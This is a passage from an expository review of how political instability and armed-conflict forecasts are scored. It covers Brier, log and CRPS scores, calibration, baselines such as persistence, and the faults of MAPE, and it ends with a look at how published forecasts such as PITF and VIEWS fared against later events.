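Raising the forecast for flagged countries would reduce the error on those 18 onsets but increase it by more on the 233 false alarms. If the true risks were 7.2% and 0.3%, even a forecaster who knew them exactly could not expect a better score than 0.0158. Hoessly argues more generally that a score close to that of the base-rate forecast does not mean a model is useless, because even perfect probabilities can score almost the same. A model that ranks cases well can place most of the onsets in one fifth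 of the cases, even if no single case is likely to have an onset.

The 5% improvement is also slightly too high, because it uses the observed rates, which a forecaster in 1994 would not have known. Splitting the flagged cases into the top two tenths, again with their observed rates, would lower the score to 0.0155, a 6.5% improvement. Finer groups would lower it further, partly because they would fit chance differences among the 21 onsets.

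### The log score and calibration

The log score, also known as the ignorance score, is the average of −ln(*p*) for cases with an event and −ln(1 − *p*) for cases without one. In the PITF test, the base-rate forecast scores 0.0855 and the two-group forecast scores 0.0684, an improvement of 20%. The same two-group forecast improves the Brier score by only 5%, so percentage improvements in the two scores are not comparable.

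The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. If an onset occurs after a forecast of 0.3%, the Brier error is 0.994 and the log score is 5.8. After a forecast of 0.03%, they are 0.999 and 8.1. This sensitivity is useful when the difference between a small risk and a negligible one matters, but one confident mistake can dominate the average log score. An onset after a forecast of exactly zero gives an infinite score, so forecasters usually set a minimum probability.

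Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, a researcher sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the average forecast in each group with the share of cases in which the event happened.

Forecasts can rank countries very well and still be terribly calibrated. Leaving out the correction for the PITF team's sampling would multiply the odds of every forecast by about 17, so the 7.2% would become 57% and the 0.3% would become 4.9%. The order of the countries would not change, so the AUC and the AUPRC would stay the same. But the average forecast would be 15%, when onsets occurred in only 1.7% of cases, and the Brier score would be 0.068, about four times worse than forecasting the base rate for every case. The task force's early forecasts, which King criticised, had this kind of error.

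A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecast of 1.7% for every country would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not have helped anyone decide which countries to watch. A low Brier score does not guarantee good calibration, because the score also depends on the base rate and on how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones.

Baillie and colleagues checked calibration by dividing their forecasts into tenths. Most of the results were within the expected range, but both models tended to predict too many onsets in the riskiest groups. They suggest this is because instability has become less common since the late 1960s. A model trained on a more violent period will overstate later risks even if it still ranks countries well. Forecasters can partly fix this by giving more weight to recent years when estimating the general level of risk.

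### Baselines

A score shows skill only when compared with the score of a simpler method. The simplest baseline is to forecast the global base rate for every country-year, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and, in the PITF test, a Brier score of 0.0166. The forecaster has to estimate the rate from earlier years, but this has little effect on the score. Using the 1.9% from the full PITF record instead of the test period's 1.7% would add only about 0.000005 to the Brier score.

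Another baseline is each country's past rate of onsets. Most countries have had no onsets or only one or two, so the raw rate is unreliable, and a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad log score if an onset occurs. A simple solution is to combine each country's record with some imaginary years at the global rate. If the forecaster adds 50 such years at 1.9%, a country with no onsets in 40 years has an estimated risk of (0 + 0.95)/90, or 1.1%, and one with two onsets in 40 years has an estimated risk of 3.3%.

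Predicting onsets from whether a country had an earlier episode would probably have been a weak baseline in the PITF test. According to Goldstone and colleagues' list of episodes, 12 of the 21 onsets were in countries with an earlier episode, such as Nepal, Lesotho and Haiti, and the other nine were in countries without one, such as Albania, Niger and Côte d'Ivoire. Roughly half of the countries in the ranking had also had an earlier episode, so this baseline would have narrowed the search very little.

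Time since the last event is much more informative when the data include frequent relapses. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) forecasts monthly outbreaks of violence, defined as any month with at least one death that follows a month without any. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence. A random forest had an AUC of 0.92 with only three predictors: the time since the last month with any deaths, the last with at least 50, and the last with at least 500. Adding the topics of millions of news articles left the AUC at 0.92.

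When the same forecasts were scored only for countries that had had no deaths for ten years, the history model's AUC fell to 0.53, about the level of chance, while the model with news and history reached 0.79. A reader who saw only the overall AUC would conclude that news added nothing, even though it was the only useful information about new conflicts. Without the history baseline, a reader might also be impressed by an AUC of 0.92 from a model that had mostly learned that recent violence tends to return.

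The PITF's five-year rule leaves out most of the relapses that make conflict history a strong predictor in Mueller and Rauh's data. Researchers should test several baselines, because one that is very hard to beat for one outcome can be nearly worthless for another.

A small logistic regression is usually the most demanding baseline for yearly onset data. A machine-learning model with hundreds of predictors should at least beat a model with Baillie and colleagues' three predictors on the same cases. Mueller and Rauh made a similar comparison using predictors based on the PITF model: political institutions, conflicts in neighbouring countries and child mortality. These forecast outbreaks much worse than conflict history did, and adding them to news and conflict history did not consistently improve the forecasts.

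Forecasters of death counts also compare their models with simple benchmarks. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) includes benchmarks that forecast zero deaths everywhere or repeat the last observed month's count with some added uncertainty. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) uses "conflictology" benchmarks, which treat an area's past death counts as the range of possible future ones.

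The baseline must have the same information as the model. If the model uses data up to 1993 to forecast 1995, the history baseline should also stop at 1993. Giving the baseline older data would make the model look better than it is.

### Choosing scores and reporting uncertainty

The right score depends on what someone will do with the forecast.

| Use | Scores to report | Useful baseline |
|---|---|---|
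| Ranked watch list | Recall and precision at the actual length of the list, plus AUC or AUPRC | A list of the same length based on years since the last event |
| Probability forecast | Brier or log score, and calibration by risk group | The base rate and a small logistic regression |
| Yes-or-no alarm | All four counts, recall and precision | Never raising the alarm, and a simple rule with the same number of alarms |

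The length of a watch list should match the number of countries its users can study. An office that can study 12 countries a year has little use for results calculated for a list of 25. In the PITF test, halving the list to the top tenth would have raised precision from 7% to about 11% but lowered recall from 86% to 67%. The best cut-off for an alarm depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed events, which no accuracy score includes unless the researcher adds them.

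All of these scores should be reported with the number of events and a measure of uncertainty. If we treat country-years as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 95% for the PITF model's recall of 86%, and about 5% to 11% for its precision of 7%. The second interval is probably too narrow, because the same countries tend to rank in the top fifth from one year to the next, so repeated false alarms for one country are not independent mistakes.

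Resampling whole countries instead of single rows accounts for this repetition, while resampling whole years, as Baillie and colleagues did, allows for crises that affect many countries at once. To compare two models, the researcher should score both on each resampled dataset and report the interval for the difference between their scores.

A wide interval can also make a result look more reassuring than it is. Baillie and colleagues' one-year AUPRC for 1975 to 1999 had a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.18. The score for 2000 to 2015 was 0.078, and they took its falling inside that interval as evidence that the model was not overfitted. But a score of 0.05 would also have fallen inside the interval, despite being less than half the original AUPRC.

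## Judging MAPE and other errors for indices and death counts

A forecast of a stability score or a death count is rarely exactly right, so what matters is how far it was from the actual value. Many studies express that distance as a percentage and report the average, called the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = (100/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ| / |*y*ᵢ|

Here *y*ᵢ is the actual value, *f*ᵢ is the forecast and *n* is the number of forecasts. If a forecaster predicts 40 when the actual value is 50, and 220 when it is 200, the errors are 20% and 10%, and the MAPE is 15%. The measure works well for quantities that stay far above zero, such as a country's population, but stability scores and death counts are often not far above zero.

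### Zeros, signs and low forecasts

MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so it is undefined when that value is zero. In the monthly country data for *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, 87% of the death counts are zero. The share is lower in yearly data, because one deadly month makes the whole year's count positive, but most country-years still have no battle deaths.

Some forecasters drop the cases with zero deaths and average the rest. A forecast of 5,000 deaths in Norway then adds nothing to the average error if nobody dies there, so false alarms carry no penalty. Others add a tiny number to the denominator. With 0.001 added, a forecast of one death in a peaceful month has an error of 100,000%, and the average depends almost entirely on the number the forecaster happened to add.

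The WGI political stability score causes a different problem because it runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. In the table below, every forecast is off by 0.10. The last row adds 2.5 to both values in the first row, which moves the bottom of the scale to about zero.

| Actual value | Forecast | Error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 200% |
| −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2.55 | 2.65 | 0.10 | 4% |

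Adding 2.5 to every score cuts the percentage error from 200% to 4% without changing the countries or the quality of the forecast. Zero on this scale is a point near the middle, not an absence of stability, and countries with scores close to it get very large percentage errors.

Several large countries have scores close to zero. *Political stability*, a ranking based on World Bank data, lists 2024 scores of −0.10 for the United States, 0.12 for Germany and 1.13 for Japan. A forecast that missed by 0.10 would have a percentage error of 100% for the United States, 83% for Germany and 9% for Japan. The World Bank also introduced a 0–100 version of the scores in its 2025 update, so the same forecast could now have a different MAPE on each scale.

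Even when every value is positive, MAPE favours forecasts that are too low. A forecast of deaths cannot go below zero, so the error from forecasting too few deaths cannot exceed 100%, while the error from forecasting too many has no limit. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 deaths are equally likely. The table gives the expected error of four forecasts under MAPE and three alternatives. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The last column is the RMSE after replacing each count *y* with ln(1 + *y*).

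| Forecast | MAPE | MAE | RMSE | RMSE of log counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 36.0 | 57.4 | 2.469 |
| 10 | 330% | 33.0 | 52.2 | 1.615 |
| 12 | 403% | 33.7 | 51.2 | 1.606 |
| 37 | 1,311% | 42.0 | 44.7 | 1.929 |

Expected MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 1 death, although 10 or more deaths are twice as likely as 1. MAE is lowest at 10 (the median of the three values), RMSE at 37 (their mean) and the log measure at about 12. All four forecasts come from the same beliefs about the conflict, so a forecaster has to know the error measure before choosing a single number. Modellers who select by MAPE will tend to pick models that understate the deadliest conflicts.

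### A forecast for six Gulf states

*Forecasting Political Stability in GCC Countries* (Goldani, 2024) used MAPE to judge forecasts of the WGI political stability score for the Gulf Cooperation Council members (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain). The abstract reports MAPE values "under 10%, indicating reliable predictions".

Goldani started with 266 World Bank indicators and kept, for each country, the ten whose movements over time most resembled those of the stability score. Goldani measured resemblance with the Edit Distance on Real sequence, which counts how many values must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one series into the other. Goldani then fitted XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, to each country's data.

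Each country has very little data. The World Bank published the scores every second year until 2002, and CEIC's *Saudi Arabia Country Governance Indicators* lists 19 values for 1996 to 2017. Goldani trained on 1996 to 2018, which gives about 20 values per country for a model with ten predictors. Goldani's article also lists typical values for XGBoost's settings, and a full grid search over them would compare 186,624 combinations.

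The selected predictors seem to come from a search through many trending series. For Qatar they include the male population, the population of the largest city and the number of fixed broadband subscriptions. Oman's ten include manufacturing output twice, in constant local currency and in current dollars. Goldani chose from 266 candidates, so ten could easily have matched the stability score by chance, especially since series that rise or fall steadily tend to resemble each other.

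The test years may also have influenced this choice. Goldani describes selecting the predictors before splitting the data into training and test years and does not say that the selection excluded the test years. If it included them, the test scores are too good because of the kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The year 2018 appears in both the training period (1996 to 2018) and the test period (2018 to 2023), so one of the six test values may have been in the training data.

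The test was easier than real forecasting in another way. To forecast the five years after 2023, Goldani first extended each predictor with ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series from its own past values and errors. The article introduces this step only after the test, so the test apparently used the recorded predictor values for 2018 to 2023. A forecaster in 2018 would not have known, for example, what Bahrainis would spend on foreign travel in 2023. The published MAPE therefore leaves out the errors from forecasting the predictors, which could be large after five years.

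The article's descriptions of its errors are hard to reconcile. In the text, Goldani calls the training errors "good" for all six countries, and the test performance good for Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar but only "reasonable" for Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait. Many forecasters use a rule of thumb from a 1982 textbook by Colin Lewis, which calls a MAPE below 10% highly accurate, 10% to 20% good and 20% to 50% reasonable. On that scale, all of Goldani's labels would mean errors above 10%, which would contradict the abstract. Goldani gives no cut-offs, so the labels may come from a different scale, on which errors below 10% can be "good" or "reasonable".

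Even a correct figure of under 10% would be hard to interpret, because Goldani reports no baseline. A suitable one would be to repeat each country's most recent value, which requires no model. Goldani concludes that stability will change only slightly in almost all six countries over the next five years. That may be true, but it could also result from the method. A model made of ordinary decision trees cannot continue a trend beyond its training data. If Qatar's population passes the highest level in that data, the trees will predict as if it were still at that level. With many steadily growing predictors, such a model can end up forecasting values close to the most recent ones, as the baseline would.

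### Repeating the last value

A persistence forecast predicts that the next value will equal the last known one. Comparing it fairly with Goldani's model would require all six countries' scores for 2017 to 2023 from the version of the data file that Goldani used, which Goldani does not name. Published figures for single countries give a rough idea of the errors to expect.

In the older version of the data on CEIC's page, Saudi Arabia's score fell from −0.465 in 2016 to −0.621 in 2017. A persistence forecast, which repeats the 2016 value, would have been off by 0.156, or 25%. CEIC's Chinese-language Oman page, *阿曼 OM*, gives scores of 0.760 and 0.742 for the same years, so the same method would have been off by 0.018, or 2.4%. A model with a MAPE just under 10% would therefore have been clearly better than persistence for Saudi Arabia that year, but clearly worse for Oman.

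Extending Oman's series with the 2023 score of 0.587 from Trading Economics' *Oman* page would seem to give an error of 26% for a forecast that holds the 2017 value until 2023. Revisions to the data could account for part of that error, because Trading Economics took its figure from the World Bank in 2026, years after the CEIC figures.

A longer series from a single version is available for Bahrain. The World Bank table, last updated on 7 November 2024, gives the upper end of the 90% confidence range for each country's percentile rank in political stability. Bahrain's value was 25.2 in 2017, then 28.8, 38.7, 39.6, 41.5, 46.2 and 46.4 from 2018 to 2023. Goldani forecast different scores, so we can't use these values to judge the model, but we can use them to see how well simple rules forecast a closely related measure over the same six years.

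| Rule for forecasting Bahrain, 2018–2023 | MAPE | MAE (points) | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year's value | 9% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Continue the 2000–2017 trend from last year's value | 16% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Hold the 2017 value for all six years | 36% | 15.0 | 16.1 |

Repeating last year's value gives a MAPE below 10% without using any of the 266 indicators. The next rule subtracts 2.6 points from last year's value, because Bahrain's value fell by an average of 2.6 points a year between 2000 and 2017. Bahrain's value then rose in every year of the test, so this rule always predicted the wrong direction. Its MAPE of 16% would still count as "good" on Lewis's scale.

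If a forecaster has to predict all six years at the end of 2017, the persistence forecast is the 2017 value for every year. Its MAPE is 36%, four times that of the yearly rule. Goldani's test falls between these two tasks, since the model had no stability scores after 2018 but apparently had up-to-date predictors. A MAPE under 10% could be impressive compared with holding the 2017 value, or ordinary compared with updating it each year.

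The Bahrain data also show how an overlapping year can lower the MAPE. Using the 2018 value as the forecast for every year from 2019 to 2023 gives a MAPE of 32%. Counting 2018 as a test year too, with an error of zero, lowers it to 27%.

MAE is the best default for a single index because it does not depend on where zero lies and is in the index's own units, so an average error of 3.5 percentile points is easy to understand. RMSE suits users for whom one large error is worse than several small ones. In the yearly persistence forecast, the jump of 9.9 points in 2019 accounts for 47% of the total absolute error but 71% of the total squared error.

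Neither measure can be compared directly between indices with different units. For that, a forecaster can divide the model's MAE by the MAE of a persistence forecast:

scaled error = MAE of the model / MAE of persistence

A scaled error below 1 means that the model beat persistence. The trend rule for Bahrain has a MAPE of 16%, which doesn't show how it compares with persistence. Its scaled error is 6.16/3.53, or 1.74, so its errors were 74% larger than those of a persistence forecast.

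Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the best-known version in 2006, partly because of the faults of percentage errors, but Goldani cites their article in support of using MAPE. Their version divides a model's error by the average one-step persistence error in the training data, so the divisor does not change with the test period. Dividing by the persistence error in the test period, as in the Bahrain example, makes it easier to see whether a model beat persistence on the same cases.

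Scaled errors can also fail for death counts. A country with no deaths throughout the training period has a persistence error of zero, so its scaled error is undefined. Averaging the errors over all countries before dividing solves this, but the result then depends mostly on the countries with the worst wars.

### Why smooth indices are hard to forecast better

An index such as the WGI stability score changes slowly because it averages the judgements of many experts and firms, who seldom all change their minds in the same year. The World Bank also carries some survey results forward between rounds, which makes the score even smoother. Last year's score therefore provides most of the information available for predicting this year's.

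Some arithmetic shows how little room this leaves. Suppose that the scores of all countries have a variance of 1 and that the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's is 0.98. If the variance stays the same from year to year, the average squared error of persistence is

2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.04

which means an RMSE of 0.20. The best straight-line forecast from last year's score moves every country 2% of the way towards the global average. Its average squared error is

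1 − 0.98² = 0.0396

and its RMSE is 0.199. The best possible use of last year's score improves the RMSE by half a percent. If the correlation were 0.50, the same method would improve it by 13%.

Any larger improvement must come from information about changes that last year's score does not reflect, such as a disputed succession or a new insurgency. Goldani's yearly indicators of trade and consumption are unlikely to provide much of this information. Some of the yearly change is also measurement noise, which no predictor could forecast.

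A high *R*² is no better as evidence. *R*² measures how much smaller a model's squared errors are than those from forecasting the average for every country. In the same example, persistence has an *R*² of 0.96 because countries differ far more from each other than from their own scores a year earlier. A model that captured only broad differences between countries, such as Norway being more stable than Yemen, could also score well.

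*The Role of Political Stability in the Context of ESG Models* (2023) compares eight algorithms for predicting the WGI score of 193 countries by *R*², MAE and two squared-error measures. The ranking shows which algorithm fitted best, but that algorithm would also have to beat a persistence forecast to show forecasting skill. The study's main forecast is an average rise in stability of 0.25%. If this percentage refers to the original score, it has the same fault as MAPE, because it divides by a score that can be zero or negative. For example, a rise from −0.10 to −0.05 is an improvement but is calculated as a change of −50%.

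A better test is to forecast the change in the score instead of its level. Persistence always predicts a change of zero, so a model can no longer score well just by separating generally stable countries from unstable ones. For Saudi Arabia in 2017, a forecast of −0.55 would have predicted the direction and just over half of the fall, while persistence predicted none of it. Forecasters can also report errors separately for the years with the largest changes, provided they also score false alarms in the quiet years. Charts of forecast and actual levels are a poor substitute because a persistence forecast is the actual line moved one year to the right, and on a smooth index the two lines look almost the same.

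### Errors for death counts

Death counts are much less smooth than indices. Most months have no deaths and a few have thousands, so the choice between MAE, RMSE and logarithms matters more than it does for an index.

Forecasting the median minimises expected MAE. If a country has a 60% chance of no deaths next month and a 40% chance of 500, a forecast of zero has an expected MAE of 200 and a forecast of 500 has an expected MAE of 300. Zero therefore scores better, although it does not reflect the 40% chance of 500 deaths. MAE is more useful for wars already under way, where zero is no longer the most likely count.

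Forecasting the mean minimises expected RMSE. The mean would be 200 in this example, so the forecast at least shows that violence may occur. But minimising RMSE can also obscure where violence will occur. Suppose that one of ten neighbouring areas will have 50 deaths and the rest none, but nobody knows which. Forecasting 5 deaths in every area gives a total squared error of 2,250. Forecasting zero everywhere gives 2,500, and placing all 50 deaths in one area at random gives 4,500 on average. The spread-out forecast has the lowest error of the three even though no area will have 5 deaths.

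Schincariol's *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows a similar pattern on the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven squares exceeded that number. Squared error may not be the only cause, since many models also use deaths in neighbouring squares as predictors.

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest wars. The usual formula adds 1 to every count because the logarithm of zero is undefined:

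log error = |ln(1 + *y*) − ln(1 + *f*)|

If the forecast is 10 and the actual count is 100, the error is 4.62 − 2.40, or 2.22. A forecast of 1,000 for the same month has an error of 2.29, so forecasts that are ten times too low or ten times too high have about the same error. This measure suits users who care about proportional changes, such as an aid agency that wants to know whether a small conflict will double.

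The same property can seem absurd in human terms. The log error is 0.69 both for forecasting no deaths when one person dies and for forecasting 1,000 deaths when 2,000 people die. The added 1 is also arbitrary, and changing it has large effects near zero. Adding 0.1 instead would raise the error for the single missed death to 2.40 but leave the error for the 1,000 missed deaths at 0.69.

The VIEWS organisers used log counts in their previous competition but dropped them in 2023 for this reason. They also expected the original scale to reward models that forecast more than zero deaths. But on the original scale, a model's average error can depend on one or two wars, so a forecaster should also report the log error and the constant added before taking logs.

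### Scoring a whole distribution

A single-number forecast cannot distinguish a small chance of a massacre from a near-certainty of minor violence. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2, assuming no deaths otherwise. The VIEWS organisers give this example with one death instead of two in the second forecast, which makes its mean 0.6, not the 1.2 they state. The error doesn't affect their argument, which led them to ask contestants for 1,000 possible death counts for each month instead of a single count.

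Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer. The other term is 0 for numbers below the actual count *y* and 1 for *y* and above. The score sums the squared difference between the two terms over all possible counts, so lower is better. For a forecast that gives one number with certainty, CRPS equals the absolute error. Schincariol calls CRPS the probabilistic counterpart of MAE.

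The organisers compare two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, forecast A is wrong by 0.1 over the range from 0 to 101, so its CRPS is 101 × 0.1², or 1.01. If 101 people die, it is wrong by 0.9 over the same range, so its CRPS is 101 × 0.9², or 81.81. Forecast B scores 30 in both cases.

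The organisers average the two cases and prefer forecast B, which scores 30 against forecast A's 41.41. That average treats 101 deaths as equally likely as none. If deaths occurred in 13% of months, as in their data, and always numbered 101, forecast A would average 11.5 and forecast B would still average 30. Forecast A is better as long as deaths occur in fewer than 36% of months, so a high estimate of risk improves CRPS only where the risk is high.

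The interval score suits users who plan around a range, such as an agency deciding how many people its emergency stocks should cover. For a 90% interval from *L* to *U*, it is

interval score = (*U* − *L*) + 20 × (distance by which the actual count falls outside the interval)

The 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the share of cases that should fall outside the interval. An interval from 0 to 101 scores 101 if the actual count falls inside it. If 300 people die, it scores 101 + (20 × 199), or 4,081, while an interval from 0 to 400 scores only 400. The penalty discourages intervals that are too narrow, and the width term discourages uselessly wide ones.

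This score ignores how the forecast spreads its probability within the interval. Forecast A scores 101 and forecast B scores 120 whether there are no deaths or 101, although one assigns peace a very high probability and the other assigns it 50%. The score therefore works best alongside CRPS.

The organisers' other measure is a version of the log score that groups death counts into 11 bins, such as 0, 1–2, 26–50 and 101–250. It depends only on the probability given to the bin that contains the actual count. Forecast B's 120 deaths and an actual count of 101 are in the same bin, so the forecast's 50% probability counts in full. To avoid infinite penalties, the organisers add one imaginary forecast to each bin, which makes 6.92 the worst possible score.

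These measures can rank the same forecasts differently. The table shows how the organisers' zero-deaths benchmark and their persistence benchmark, which repeats the last known count, scored for 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark, country-months | CRPS, 2018–2022 | CRPS, 2018–2023 | Binned log score, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 57.5 | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| Last known count | 54.0 | 158.2 | 1.14 |

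Persistence had a slightly better CRPS than zero until 2022, but its score for 2023 alone was 679, against 54 for zero, which reversed the ranking. Its forecasts for 2023 repeated the death counts of October 2022, when the war in northern Ethiopia was extremely deadly. A peace agreement ended that war in November, so Ethiopia probably explains most of the change. The binned log score limits the effect of any single war, and persistence scores better than zero on it over the full period. A benchmark that used each country's counts from the previous 12 months as its range of possible outcomes beat both, with a CRPS of 49.4 and a binned log score of 0.65. A model of monthly deaths should have to beat that benchmark as well as simple persistence.

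Differences between models look tiny when the data cover small areas, because almost every area is peaceful. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* covers 13,110 map squares in Africa and the Middle East, and fewer than 0.4% have any deaths in an average month. An improvement of 0.01 in the average CRPS, which is measured in deaths, adds up to 131 a month over all the squares. The study's simulations also suggest that small differences in the scores reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality.

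The study also includes a comparison limited to countries and years in which violence occurred, where its own models clearly beat the benchmarks. Users care most about these cases, but selecting them afterwards favours models that forecast too much violence everywhere, because it leaves out the peaceful places where those forecasts were wrong. Selecting places by what was known beforehand, such as whether violence had killed anyone there in the previous year, would keep the focus on dangerous areas and still count false alarms.

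## How published forecasts fared against later events

A researcher who withholds 1995 to 2004 from the training data can still know which countries collapsed in those years, and that knowledge can influence the choice of predictors. Publishing a forecast before the event removes this problem. Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, therefore reserve the word "forecasting" for predictions about outcomes that have not happened yet. Another useful test is to apply an existing model to years after its original data ended.

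### The PITF model after 2004

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) extended the test of the PITF model by ten years. From 2005 to 2014, 35% of instability onsets (6 of 17) occurred in countries that the model ranked in the top fifth for risk, compared with 86% in the original test.

A random ranking would put three or four of 17 onsets in the top fifth, and would catch six or more about 11% of the time. The later result of 6 of 17 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model still had any skill, and the 95% confidence interval for that hit rate runs from about 17% to 59%. The evidence for a decline from the earlier 18 of 21 is much stronger. If the true hit rate had been the same in both decades, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries. That calculation probably overstates the evidence because it treats onsets as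 independent, even though one uprising helped set off others.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings do not fully explain the decline. The uprisings are an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the PITF model rates full autocracy as the safest type of government. But to explain the whole decline, they would have to account for ten of the model's 11 misses, because a model that caught six onsets could have missed only one and still matched the earlier 86%. Fewer than ten countries had an uprising serious enough to count.

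Bowlsby and colleagues found that the accuracy of the PITF team's model varied substantially between periods and peaked in the decade the team used for its test. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Overfitting probably contributed to this peak, but it can't be the whole explanation. The team chose the predictors using data from 1955 to 2003, so overfitting alone should have made the model look good throughout those years, not just at the end.

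The result also weakens the PITF team's argument that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. If factional democracy predicted instability well in one decade and poorly in the next, its earlier success is poor evidence that it is a lasting cause. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against using prediction exercises to settle disputes between theories in favor of either side.

They found similar problems with two other models. One was Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings, so Chenoweth was partly checking her own forecasts. The other was a 2013 model by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, which covers both the start and the continuation of armed conflicts. A quirk in one dataset is unlikely to explain problems in three models of different outcomes. However, these are not three independent tests, because the models share several predictors and were tested on the same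 turbulent years.

### Forecasts of armed conflict to 2050

Hegre and colleagues had used that model to publish forecasts four decades ahead, in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*. Forecasting that far ahead requires future values for the predictors. The researchers took these from projections by the United Nations and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, except for conflict itself, which they simulated. For each year, the simulation draws whether each country is in conflict, then updates the country's history and its neighbours' surroundings before drawing the next year. A country's forecast probability of conflict in 2030 is the share of many runs in which it is in conflict that year.

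An invented example shows how the effect of a country's initial state fades in such a simulation. Suppose a country at peace has a 2% chance of being in conflict the following year, and a country in conflict has an 85% chance of still being in conflict. After nine years, the chance of being in conflict is about 10% for a country that started at peace and 28% for one that started in conflict. Knowing the initial state therefore still helps this kind of forecast after nine years, an advantage that forecasts of onsets lack.

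Before publication, the researchers fitted the model to data from 1970–2000 and tested it on 2007–2009, where its AUC was 0.937. With an alarm threshold of 30%, the model correctly identified 79% of the country-years in conflict and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful ones. If 24 of 160 countries were in conflict, it would have identified 19 and raised 12 false alarms, a precision of about 60%. This precision is far higher than any of the onset models achieve, mainly because most of these cases are continuing conflicts.

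Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, compared the forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. They judged the forecasts meaningful and reasonably accurate, with better results for major conflicts than for minor ones, but the model had missed some important regional changes. In a blog post about the comparison, *Can We Predict Civil War?*, Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021) report that the model did not predict the wars in Libya and Syria, but they count Burkina Faso and Sri Lanka among its successes. The model had no predictors for some of the factors behind its failures.

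The researchers were evaluating their own forecasts, and their verdict is more favourable than that of Bowlsby and colleagues. Both verdicts can be right, because a model that predicts that Afghanistan's war will continue is counted as correct every year it does, and these easy successes can outweigh a few missed onsets. The test was slightly less strict than it sounds, because the team made the forecasts in 2011, when the first of the nine years was already over.

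According to the same PRIO post, the forecast probability of war in the United States was around 10% in every year from 2010. The outcome in a single country cannot confirm or refute such a figure.

The forecast global trend has been a clearer failure so far. PRIO's *Conflict Prediction* summarised the result as a steady decline that would halve the number of conflicts by 2050. In 2025, however, the number reached its highest level since 1946. It could still fall by 2050, but it has risen over the first 16 years of the forecast.

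### Leadership changes in 2014

Andreas Beger, Cassy Dorff and Michael Ward published near-real-time forecasts of irregular leadership changes for the middle of 2014, using data through March of that year. They named Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the most likely cases.

Only one of the five forecasts was correct, for Thailand, where the army seized power in May 2014. Ukraine and Egypt elected new presidents that spring, and Bosnia had no irregular change. Yemen's president resigned under pressure from rebels in January 2015, months after the forecast period ended. One correct forecast in five is good for an event that happens in about 1% of countries in any six months. But Thailand had been in open political crisis since late 2013, and an analyst without a model would probably have named it too.

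A longer record would be more convincing but takes years to build. At a rate of 45 irregular changes in 13 years, a six-month forecast period would contain fewer than two events worldwide on average. Even a forecaster who published every month would need almost six years to observe 20.

### What VIEWS publishes

VIEWS partly avoids this scarcity by forecasting deaths, which can be checked in every country every month. Its country forecasts cover the world, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS*. During the 2023/24 challenge, finer forecasts covered Africa and the Middle East in squares about 55 kilometres wide.

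Many of the inputs are familiar from country-year models. Hegre (2023) lists V-Dem's data on political institutions, the World Development Indicators and news topics from Mueller and Rauh's method. The inputs also include detailed measures of past violence in the country and its neighbours, with recent months counting most. Hegre describes one way of turning these into a death count, the hurdle model:

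expected deaths = probability of any deaths × expected deaths if there are any

A country with a 10% chance of violence, and 200 expected deaths if violence occurs, gets a forecast of 20.

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Picking ten countries at random would produce fewer than one match on average. A far better comparison would be a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries, which might do almost as well as VIEWS because most large wars last more than a year.

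### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

The VIEWS challenge compared models on events that had not yet happened. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes 24 sets of forecasts from thirteen teams. The forecasts covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025, used data up to April 2024, and were due in late June 2024. PRIO (2024) put them on a public dashboard before the outcomes were known. The teams also made forecasts for 2018 to 2023 using only the data that preceded each year, but they already knew what had happened in those years, so good scores there are weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

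An earlier VIEWS contest gave reason for modest expectations, since a forecast of no change had beaten most of its models on common measures. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* emphasised that combining the contest's forecasts gave a better result than the average entry. That is easy for any averaged forecast to achieve, and beating the no-change forecast would have been more impressive.

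The hardest benchmark to beat in the new challenge was "conflictology", which forecasts from a place's death counts over the past 12 months. The organisers added it after the challenge began, but one team, Drauz and Becker, had already built its entry on the same idea.

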